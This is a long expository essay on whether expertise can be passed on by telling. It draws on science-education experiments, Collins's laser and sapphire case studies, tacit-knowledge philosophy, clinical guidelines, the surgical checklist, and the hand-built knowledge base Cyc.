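Deanna Kuhn and David Dean, psychologists at Columbia University, doubted that a short lesson would change what children do without instructions. In *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?* (2005), they argue that knowing how to carry out a fair test is less important than knowing why to use one. People choose a method because they have some idea of what it will do for them, so pupils who use it because a teacher told them to may drop it when the teacher leaves.

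They worked with 11- and 12-year-olds at a low-performing city school, using a computer program in which pupils investigate what affects the risk of an earthquake. Each site in the program has five features, such as soil type and water temperature, and each feature has two possible values. Only 80 of the 496 possible pairs of sites, or 16 per cent, differ in just one feature and so make a fair comparison. Twelve pupils used the program for 12 sessions over eight weeks. From the second session on, a researcher suggested that they start by trying to find out about just one feature, which the researcher named. Nobody told them to keep the other features the same.

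At the end, the pupils worked alone and without the suggestion. In four rounds they could draw up to three conclusions that their evidence supported, and 75 per cent drew at least two. Of another 12 pupils, who had practised for just as long without the suggestion, only 8 per cent drew at least two. None of 18 pupils who were new to the program did.

The untaught pupils' stated aims help to explain why they did so badly. When the program asked which features they wanted to find out about, they chose three or more at once 83 per cent of the time. Pupils who want to learn about several features from one comparison have a reason to change them all, so the unfair tests followed from a bad question. A sentence that corrected the question led many pupils to the right method, even though it didn't state the method.

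However, the improvement did not transfer well. When the pupils moved to a program with the same structure but about a sailing ship, only four of the 12 (33 per cent) drew at least two valid conclusions. After three months, when they returned to the earthquake program, three (25 per cent) did. Kuhn and Dean had warned that children might abandon a method they had learned from brief instruction, but most of their own pupils stopped using it reliably even after eight weeks of practice.

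Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, then compared the two approaches over a longer period, with three groups of 15 fourth-graders. One group worked for 12 sessions over ten weeks on problems that required controlling variables. Another did the same after a lesson on the rule, and the third had only the lesson. Dean and Kuhn conclude that the lesson was neither necessary nor sufficient for pupils to acquire the rule securely and keep it. They describe learning it as gradual and dependent on practice.

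So the early lead from a single lesson did not last unless the children kept using the rule. The finding that children don't need the lesson is less certain. Practice alone was enough for some of these fourth-graders, but it had barely helped the older pupils at the city school, and Kuhn and Dean say that children from more privileged backgrounds tend to make more progress on their own. Ten weeks is also a long time to spend learning a rule that most of Klahr and Nigam's children could use within a day, even if they would have needed more practice to retain it.

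Chen and Klahr's seven-month result seems to conflict with this, but the tests may explain some of the difference. A question about how to design an experiment reminds children of what they learned. In an open investigation, they have to think of the rule themselves, as Schwartz and Bransford's students had to when they predicted what people would remember.

### Why explanation helps beginners

The main theory behind explicit instruction is cognitive load theory, which the Australian psychologist John Sweller developed. It starts from the fact that working memory can deal with only a few things at once. A child at the ramps must track four settings on each ramp, remember which variable the question is about and compare two distances. A child in the discovery condition must also search for a principle without knowing what it will look like. An explanation spares the child that search and leaves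 more attention for understanding the principle.

The theory predicts that this matters most when a learner has to consider many things together. Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper “Let's talk evidence”*, give the examples of writing an essay and rearranging an equation. The symbols of the chemical elements are easier because a pupil can learn each one separately. Speech loses most connections when there are many of them, as happens when people describe a flat aloud. But a beginner left alone with a densely connected subject can't keep the connections in mind either, and a teacher can reduce the loss by leaving the whole example in view while explaining it.

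A worked example does this on paper. The teacher shows a beginner how to solve 3x + 5 = 20 instead of asking them to solve it: subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3 to get x = 5. Beginners who study such solutions tend to learn more than beginners who solve the same problems themselves. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect, and Sweller and colleagues say that researchers around the world have replicated it in randomised experiments. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) used the effect to argue against problem-based learning, in which students learn a subject by working on problems. They asked why solving problems should become a good way to learn when it is part of such a course.

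Explanations become less useful as learners improve and can eventually do harm, which is known as the expertise reversal effect. A pupil who can already solve an equation has to read each line of the explanation and match it to what they know, which takes up attention without teaching them anything. They would learn more from new problems. The eight children who designed four fair tests before the lesson would probably have gained little from watching someone explain four more. Sweller and colleagues therefore want teachers to explain fully at first, then gradually leave more of the work to pupils.

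They also argue more broadly from evolution. People can get information by trying things at random and testing the results, or by taking it from others. Because taking it from others is so much faster, Sweller and colleagues see no point in making students work out solutions that a teacher could show them. The argument is convincing about the quantity of information, but a pupil can receive a lot of information and be unable to use it, like Feynman's students in Brazil. Sweller and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the process "borrowing and reorganising", since the learner has to do the reorganising. The comparison with random trial also doesn't apply to pupils whose teacher asks good questions, because the questions guide what they try.

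The theory also fits poorly with some of the evidence from university courses. It predicts that beginners learn complicated material better if they hear the explanation before trying problems, and Sweller and colleagues cite an experiment of their own that supports this. Sinha and Kapur's average result favours trying problems first, except among younger pupils, who perhaps know too little to learn from a failed attempt.

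### The dispute over inquiry

The present dispute began in 2006, when Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark attacked teaching that gives students little guidance. In an article for teachers, published by the American teachers' union AFT, they also write that when material is new to students, controlled experiments "almost uniformly" favour showing them what to do and then letting them practise with corrections. But the review they single out is about pure discovery learning, which is easier to criticise than inquiry with a teacher's help.

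Inquiry, in which pupils investigate a question and work out the answer from evidence, has shaped official standards for science teaching since an influential American report in 1996. According to The Hechinger Report, Sweller and three colleagues complained in 2021 that the 1996 report had relied on theoretical articles rather than experiments, and that supporters of inquiry were ignoring unfavourable evidence.

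The argument is partly about which studies to count. Controlled experiments assign pupils at random and try to change only the teaching method. Correlational studies use large surveys to see whether pupils who do more investigations get higher or lower scores. Programme evaluations test a whole new course, which may come with new equipment and extra teacher training. Sweller's group trusts controlled experiments most and also counts correlational studies, because in its view both favour explicit instruction. It accepts programme evaluations as evidence that a course works, but not as evidence that it works because of inquiry.

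When a new course changes the teaching, the equipment and the teachers' training all at once, we can't tell which change made the difference, just as we can't when comparing two ramps that differ in steepness, surface and length. The same objection applies to the surveys, since schools where pupils do many investigations may differ from other schools in many ways. To a lesser extent, it also applies to Klahr and Nigam's study, in which the instructed children got examples, questions and explanations together.

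In their reply, *Let's talk evidence*, de Jong, Lazonder and eleven colleagues (2023) accept all three kinds of study and say that all three favour inquiry for conceptual knowledge, meaning an understanding of ideas and how they relate. They admit that each method has weaknesses and that the best choice depends on the goal, the subject and what the students already know. According to The Hechinger Report, they also grant that many studies find no difference, that unstructured inquiry fails, and that students need some prior knowledge. They recommend combining inquiry with direct instruction.

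Sweller and colleagues replied that December. They say that de Jong's group relied only on programme evaluations and ignored or disputed the rest of the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the group's own description of its review. They also object that the group has no theory of how inquiry produces learning, and so cannot say when to explain and when to let pupils investigate. It is fair to ask for such a theory, though a teaching method can work before anyone can explain why.

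Critics and defenders of inquiry disagree partly because they measure different things. Critics mostly ask whether pupils have learned facts and procedures, while defenders ask whether they understand concepts. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In Klahr and Nigam's ramp study, the two conditions differed greatly in how well children designed fair tests, but very little in how well they critiqued posters.

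The definitions have also moved closer together. Sweller and colleagues define explicit instruction in a way that lets the teacher ask many questions and set open-ended problems after the explanation. De Jong's group lets the teacher explain during an inquiry, and sometimes before it. Both sides now agree that beginners need some explicit instruction and that students should do more on their own as they learn. They still disagree about whether beginners should try to work something out before they hear the explanation.

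After a further reply in 2024, de Jong, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) proposed, in *Why not have the best of both worlds?*, building principles of direct instruction, such as demonstration, structured practice and keeping errors to a minimum, into the investigations themselves. Earlier compromises had alternated the two methods or inserted explanations where pupils needed them. The article illustrates the idea with lessons from mathematics and the sciences but does not report a trial of it. An earlier randomised trial suggests that the choice between inquiry and direct teaching may matter less than the dispute implies. Schuster (2018) compared the two and concluded that teachers can choose between them concept by concept, and for reasons other than how well pupils learn the core content.

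Australian state and federal governments nevertheless now require explicit instruction in literacy and numeracy for all students, and federal funding agreements with the states cover teaching methods, according to *A closed circuit of influence* (Blackmore, 2026). Blackmore objects that the bodies promoting this policy recognise only a narrow range of evidence. Cognitive load theory itself gives another reason for caution, because the expertise reversal effect implies that full explanations will hold back pupils who no longer need them.

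## Laser papers and clinical guidelines as instructions for experts

Experts need less explanation than pupils, yet scientists and doctors write a great deal for readers as well trained as themselves. Journal papers describe how to do an experiment, and clinical guidelines recommend how to treat a disease. Their readers have the vocabulary, the background and years of related practice, so if anyone can gain deep knowledge from words, these readers should be able to.

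### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied how a new kind of laser spread from one laboratory to the next. The TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric", uses carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure an electric current tends to jump through the gas in an arc, like lightning, but the laser needs it to spread evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the laser's axis, so an arc had no time to form. The laboratory kept the laser secret until announcing it in 1970. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

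In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) describes interviews at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at five in North America that had helped pass on the technique. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't.

Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. One visit often wasn't enough, and the builders had to call or go back. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working model, could not get it to run, and gave up.

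The missing knowledge was sometimes simple. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor, the part that stores the electric charge. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are, so anyone working from one would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, which slows the pulse of current, and the laser fails. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the capacitor held up next to the electrode on a metal frame.

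Written instructions could also specify more precision than was needed. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very accurate. One British laboratory could not make them. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked perfectly well.

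Secrecy explains part of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and visitors were unlikely to ask about a detail they didn't know mattered. The early papers served mainly to establish who had been first, so they are a poor test of how much a paper could teach. A later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American laboratory decided to follow it, but first telephoned the writers to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins published before anyone knew whether that laser worked.

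But the builders could not have written down everything even if they had wanted to, because they did not fully understand the laser. One had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Collins admits he picked a field likely to show this, since it was too new for scientists to have learned its tricks as students. Contact with the Canadians was not the only possible route, either. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind them in building a more advanced version, though neither seems to have thought of the simpler one.

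### Measuring sapphire

Collins later studied a case where the experimenters wanted to help. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, concerns a measurement that physicists at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years and nobody in the West could match. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away:

Q = π × f × τ

Here f is the number of vibrations per second and τ is the time the vibrations take to shrink to about 37 per cent of their original size. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The Russians reported a Q of up to 400 million, which gives a τ of about 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes. The best Western result was about 50 million, or less than seven minutes. This mattered to physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors, who needed mirrors made of a material with a very high Q.

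To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the measured Q lower than the crystal's true Q. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group spent three more weeks on a crystal Chekhov had left behind, tried 20 suspensions and measured a Q of only about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

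They kept going because they had watched him work and trusted him. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a Q of over 100 million. By September one of them had repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the Glasgow group learned from Chekhov could be stated in a sentence. He used a very short length of fine silk thread, where they had used piano wire. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. He also went on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a low reading, and the group said patience was the main thing he taught them.

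The grease was harder to describe. A book by the Russians already said that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it didn't say how much to use. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. Chekhov used lard or ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists found that only some of them had suitable skin, and began recording in their notebooks whether a thread carried "Fred-grease" or "George-grease". One of them told Collins that he judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal.

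An Australian group reported a replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so a visit was not essential. Collins suggests that papers could replace part of a visit by stating how difficult an experiment is. A group might report that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. A reader who fails for a month would then know this is normal.

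### Polanyi's thesis and Ryle's regress

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, along a curve of radius

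r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At 3 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 10 metres. At twice the speed it is about 42 metres. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

Polanyi concluded more broadly that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, and that the maxims of an art help only people who already have some practical grasp of it. Collins illustrates the point with algebra. A teacher can tell pupils to get all the x's on one side, but they must already know that an x in chalk means the same as an x in ink, that x need not stand for the same number in the next problem, and other conventions that nobody could list in full.

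The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a logical argument for a similar view in the 1940s. He attacked the theory that to act intelligently is to consider a rule and then apply it. People can consider rules well or badly. A doctor might recall a rule for treating fever when the patient has a broken leg. If the theory were right, the doctor would need a further rule about which rules to consider, then another rule for choosing that one, and so on without end. Since people do act intelligently, some of their skill must be something other than consulting rules. Ryle accepted that a surgeon has to learn many truths from instruction, but held that the rest must come from practice.

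In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that people use knowledge all the time without considering it. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob knows that knobs open doors, but doesn't stop to think about it. If knowledge can guide action directly, the regress never starts, and knowing how to do something may be a kind of knowing that something is true. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. They add that she must think of this way of riding in a practical manner, which someone who has only watched other cyclists does not do.

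Critics think that this practical manner of thinking is Ryle's know-how under another name. But the two sides differ less than they seem to on whether knowledge can be installed by telling. Ryle's argument works against the theory that every skilled act begins with a rule in mind. The reply shows that skill could still consist of knowing truths, but not that a speaker can put those truths into a learner's head. The Glasgow physicist knows that this much grease is right and can say so while pointing to the crystal, but the words "this much" would be useless in a letter.

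### What could have been written, and at what price

By 2010, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins had come to think that the word "tacit" covers three very different obstacles. Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten because of how people relate to one another, as when they keep a secret or don't realise what the other person doesn't know. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of the human body. Collins points out that on an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would topple so slowly that a rider could follow Polanyi's formula. Collective tacit knowledge, such as how to cycle through traffic in a particular city, belongs to a society, and riders there must judge what drivers expect of them. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reports that Collins describes individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society.

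Most of the knowledge the laser and sapphire experimenters lacked seems to be relational. The table gives an estimate of what writing it down would have taken.

| What the readers lacked | What a text would have needed |
|---|---|
| Keep the capacitor close to the electrode | One sentence, from someone who knew that it mattered |
| Roughly shaped electrodes will do | One sentence, after somebody had tried them |
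| Use a short thread and a poorer vacuum for trial runs | A few lines on choices that papers usually omit |
| Expect many failures | A count of past runs |
| Use the right amount of grease | Weighed samples or close-up film, and probably some practice |

Most of the work in writing such instructions is finding out which details matter, out of an unlimited number that a writer could mention. The blog Nintil describes an extreme case. American engineers tried to remake Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons, decades after production had stopped. They had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on it, but still needed years and millions of dollars. An impurity in the original material turned out to be essential, and nobody on the first team had known about it, so the engineers could not have learned about it by asking them.

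Nintil accepts that explanations alone cannot produce an expert, but objects to treating tacit knowledge as a mystery. A cook may be unable to explain how to tell when a steak is done, but a learner can still pick this up from many videos of steaks cooking. The essay proposes large libraries of such examples as a partial substitute for apprenticeship, a hypothesis it says people should test. These libraries would work better for the grease example than for the bicycle example.

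### Guidelines that doctors seldom open

A clinical guideline has advantages over a laser paper. Its writers want readers to succeed, and most of its recommendations, such as which drug to try first, are easy to put into words. In *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”* (2004), John Gabbay and Andrée le May report on two years of observing how family doctors and nurses in England used such texts. They studied nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist at one highly regarded practice and checked their findings at another.

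Advocates of evidence-based medicine had recommended that clinicians search for research on a patient's problem, judge its quality and apply it. The researchers never saw anyone do this, or read a guideline to solve a problem during a consultation, although the practice had guidelines on paper and on its computers. Doctors leafed through new guidelines when they arrived, mostly to reassure themselves that nothing important needed to change. Nurses used guidelines to look up unfamiliar procedures, but rarely opened the same guideline again.

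The clinicians relied on what Gabbay and le May call "mindlines", internalised guidelines that colleagues reinforce in one another. They built these from training, patients, brief reading and, above all, conversation with people they trusted. When one doctor drafted the practice's rules for treating heart failure, she started from a local hospital's guidelines because a respected cardiologist had led the team that wrote them. She assumed that he had examined all the evidence. She also read two published guidelines. Her colleagues argued about whether her draft was practical and how it fitted their own patients, but hardly questioned the science.

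So text did reach these doctors, usually after a trusted reader had digested it and a group had discussed it. A doctor who has absorbed a recommendation doesn't need to look it up, so the study does not show that guidelines fail. It recorded where decisions came from, not how often they agreed with the guidelines. It also covered only two practices, both good ones.

Gabbay and le May acknowledge that mindlines may seem "a dangerous shortcut". *10 years of mindlines*, a review of 340 publications by Wieringa and Greenhalgh (2015), includes a study of clinicians in Tanzania who diagnosed malaria too often, against national guidelines. They shared the beliefs that malaria is easier to diagnose and more acceptable as a diagnosis than the alternatives, and that missing a case is indefensible. Colleagues can pass on a mistake as easily as a good habit, and a doctor who treats for malaria may never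 learn that the patient had something else.

More recent interviews in *Guidelines or mindlines?* suggest that scepticism matters as well as habit. German family doctors who were keen on evidence-based medicine did not use a guideline on chronic kidney disease as intended. They understood the text but questioned, as English doctors had some years earlier, whether the diagnosis was relevant to their patients.

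### How much print and meetings change

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, covers 84 studies of journals, guidelines and similar texts in *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, which Giguère and colleagues updated in 2020. In the randomised trials with yes-or-no measures, such as whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug, clinicians who received the material followed the desired practice a median of 4 percentage points more often than those who received nothing. The middle half of the results ran from 1 to 9 points. In the 2012 edition, *Printed educational materials*, the median was 2 points. The material probably made little or no difference to patients' health.

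Courses and workshops do about as well. Forsetlund and colleagues combined 215 trials with more than 28,000 health professionals in Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021). Compared with no meeting, practice improved by an average of 6.8 percentage points, and the median was again 4. Patient outcomes improved by an average of 3.3 points, but the median was only 0.1.

The medical evidence does not support blaming lectures, even though the results from university courses might suggest it. Very few trials compared interactive meetings with lectures directly, and Cochrane considers their results too uncertain to use. Across all the trials, those with lecture-style teaching tended, if anything, to show larger improvements. So did those with meetings taught by an influential colleague and those aimed at simple behaviour. These are comparisons between different trials, so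 other differences between the trials may explain the larger improvements.

A four-point effect is small for an individual doctor, but it may be worth the cost of printing if thousands receive the leaflet. It also measures behaviour, which depends on more than knowledge. Some clinicians already followed the advice, and others may have known it well but disagreed, forgotten or run out of time. A text that nobody opened also counts as a failure. The trials are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to change experts' habits by telling than of whether the experts understood what they read.

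### One checklist, two results

A checklist helps people use knowledge they already have. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They check things that every surgeon knows matter, for example that they have the right patient, that they have given any needed antibiotics within the last hour, and that no sponge or needle is missing.

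*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. The results were so striking that health systems around the world adopted it, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals. The Ontario percentages in the table are adjusted for factors such as age and type of operation.

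| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths (%) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Complications (%) | 11.0 | 7.0 | 3.86 | 3.82 |

The Ontario differences could be due to chance. The figures are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with anything like the near halving in the first study.

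One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked boxes without doing the checks. The hospitals reported using the list in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of Harvard found that figure unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the list compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations, and death rates fell only among the patients in those operations. But staff may skip items in the most urgent cases, where patients are more likely to die anyway.

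Training is another possible difference. In the first study, a local team introduced the list through lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the lead researchers visited every hospital. Ontario required no formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals had their own educational programmes. Urbach and colleagues note that other studies with large benefits combined a checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists.

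The first study may also have overestimated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and people often work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the staff knew about the study either way. At one hospital, teams were already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of patients, and that figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The six steps cannot explain that fall, so perhaps the conversation among the team helped, or perhaps something unrelated to the list did.

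Urbach and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown the list to work. Haugen and colleagues (2015) then published a randomised trial from two Norwegian hospitals, which introduced the list to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The list can therefore help, though Ontario's experience suggests that issuing it is not enough. When it works, it does so by getting a team to use what they already know at the right moment rather than by teaching them something new.

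### Do experts leave rules behind?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, proposed in 1980 that people need rules only at the beginning. Their model has five stages, which they illustrate with driving. A novice follows rules that anyone could apply, such as changing up a gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things that are hard to define, such as the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and a plan, and feels responsible for the result. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to decide what to do, while an expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

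On this view, beginners need the rules, but an expert who tries to recall them performs worse. The brothers used the model to argue that programs built from experts' rules would never be more than competent. Patricia Benner applied it to nursing in the 1980s, and it became popular in medical education. Gabbay and le May's nurses fit the model, since they read a guideline for a new task and then stopped looking at it.

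The evidence for the Dreyfus brothers' model is thin. They relied mostly on descriptions of what skill feels like and on a demonstration in which the chess master Julio Kaplan held his own against a strong opponent while adding up numbers and playing at five seconds a move. Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters make more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, so deliberate thought does help them. Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy (2008) objected that there is little evidence for separate stages and that expert nurses combine intuition with analysis. The Dreyfuses did allow that experts deliberate when they have time or face something unfamiliar, which narrows the disagreement but makes the model harder to test.

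The model also leaves open what happens to the rules. The psychologist John Anderson thinks that practice converts a stated rule into a procedure the learner can carry out without recalling the words. If so, the expert still has what the teacher said, but in another form. On either account, telling helps in the early stages of learning a skill. Neither account fits the surgical checklist very well, since surgeons with decades of experience can still forget to give an antibiotic.

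### Practice without a patient

Medical students once got much of their practice on patients, whom their mistakes could hurt. A simulator, such as a rubber arm or a computer-controlled mannequin, lets students make their first mistakes without harming anyone. Cook and colleagues (2011) combined 609 studies of simulator training. Compared with no training, it improved knowledge by 1.20 standard deviations, most measures of skill by about 1.1, trainees' behavior with real patients by about 0.8, and patient outcomes by 0.50.

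These figures are large partly because most of the comparison groups learned nothing extra. When Cook and colleagues (2012) compared simulators with other teaching, such as lectures or videos, the advantage in knowledge was only 0.30. Simulator training also involves telling, because an instructor usually explains the procedure and corrects the trainee.

Researchers have studied the cost much less. Zendejas and colleagues (2013) found that only 59 of 967 comparative studies of simulation training mentioned any costs, and 15 compared them with the cost of another method. In one favourable example, junior doctors at a Chicago intensive care unit practised inserting tubes into large veins, a procedure that can cause dangerous infections. Cohen and colleagues (2010) estimated that the training cost about $112,000 a year and prevented about ten infections, each costing $82,000 to treat. That is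 a saving of about $820,000, or seven times the cost of the training. But this was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and mistakes in this procedure are unusually expensive. A simulator for a rarer or less risky task might never pay for itself.

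## Cyc and other programs given their knowledge by hand

Doctors and physicists have years of related practice when they read instructions. A computer program has none, so its builders must either supply everything it will know or give it a way to find things out. Researchers had proposed both approaches before 1960.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) first considered programming an adult mind directly. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people could do the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then educate it.

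Rewards and punishments could provide only part of that education. A pupil who hears only yes or no gets at most one bit of information from each answer. Picking one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 bits, so learning 1,000 random letters would take about 4,700 answers. Turing imagined a child learning a poem this way, with a blow for every no, and concluded that the machine would also need a language for receiving orders. He also considered building in a complete system of logic, so that the machine could reason from what its teacher said.

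In *Programs with Common Sense*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy (1960) proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by stating facts to it. He defined common sense as the ability to deduce the more immediate consequences of what one is told and already knows. He also wanted programs to learn from experience, but thought a program must be able to be told something before it could learn it, because it can hardly discover an idea that it has no simple way to represent. The best checkers program of the time, for example, could adjust how much weight it gave to features of a position, but it could not have discovered an abstract principle of the game.

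McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program is told that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that people can walk around a home, and that they can drive around a county. It should deduce that he must walk to the car. Without the general rule about driving, the program would need a separate statement for every pair of places, and a thousand places make 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2).

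The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's talk belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the man in McCarthy's example might do better to take a taxi, and that the right choice also depended on the time of his flight. Above all, he asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy replied that the example was only meant to show the kind of reasoning involved, and that the model would be easy to make more complex once the conceptual problems were solved.

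### How Cyc worked

Cyc was the largest attempt to find out whether knowledge can be installed by telling. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, started it in 1984 because programs that did well at narrow tasks kept failing for lack of ordinary knowledge about the world. In *Douglas Lenat*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalls asking about half a dozen eminent colleagues how many pieces of knowledge a program would need. One calculated how much a child could have memorised by the age of ten, and another multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker knows by the number of facts about each. They all arrived at about a million, but the number turned out to be tens of millions.

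Textbooks and encyclopedias don't contain common-sense knowledge, because their writers assume that readers have it. Lenat's staff therefore studied ordinary texts for what the writers had left out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know whose head was wet because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would state such a fact as generally as they could, perhaps as "animals have heads", and write it in a logical language.

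In logical notation, the statement that people love their children is:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies", so the line means that every person loves their children. Suppose someone tells Cyc that a person is watching their daughter take her first step, and asks whether the person is smiling. Cyc also has rules that a daughter is a child of her parent, that a first step is a significant achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something significant, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the parent is not smiling, and combines this assumption with its rules and what it was told until it reaches a contradiction. It then answers yes, and can list the steps to explain its answer.

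The logic is sound, but the rules have exceptions. Some parents don't love their children, and a parent wouldn't smile if a child's first step took her towards an open fire. Cyc therefore treats nearly all its rules as true by default, and people have to enter the exceptions as further assertions. For example, teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers don't, though a particular gym teacher may. When two arguments conflict, Cyc generally uses the more specific one.

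Other rules hold only in certain circumstances. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is wrong in the dark and during heart surgery. The staff filed each assertion under one or more contexts, such as a business meeting or a work of fiction, and required consistency only within each context. Lenat said it took them about five years to accept that the whole knowledge base could not be consistent.

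Cyc could deduce many facts that nobody had entered. It would have taken about 50 million statements to enter separately that no mouse is a moose, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living things. The staff instead entered the biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Cyc could deduce its conclusion about mice and moose again if someone deleted it, as Yudkowsky's regeneration test requires, but it could not recover a deleted rule by looking at animals.

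### What Lenat expected and what happened

Lenat planned to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc understood enough to learn by reading. He expected this to take a million or so assertions, with the reading to begin in the mid-1990s. By 1995 his team had entered about a million, which took roughly 100 person-years of work, and he wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

Cyc never produced the predicted breakthrough. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions and cost $200 million. By 2023, the work had taken about 2,000 person-years, about two-thirds of the 3,000 Turing estimated for writing an adult mind, and people were still checking each assertion by hand.

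Bar-Hillel's question also proved difficult. Cyc's general method of proof was so slow that more than a million consecutive attempts to use it ran out of time, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised methods, such as one for quadratic equations. When Cyc was too slow on a new task, the staff showed its reasoning to a human expert, asked how the expert avoided so many steps, and wrote another method.

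Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for choosing suitable patients and another for detecting insider trading. The second found a possible case after an organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, because Cyc had a rule that such people know each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of causes that could explain statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. One chain of about ten steps ended in early osteoporosis and also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

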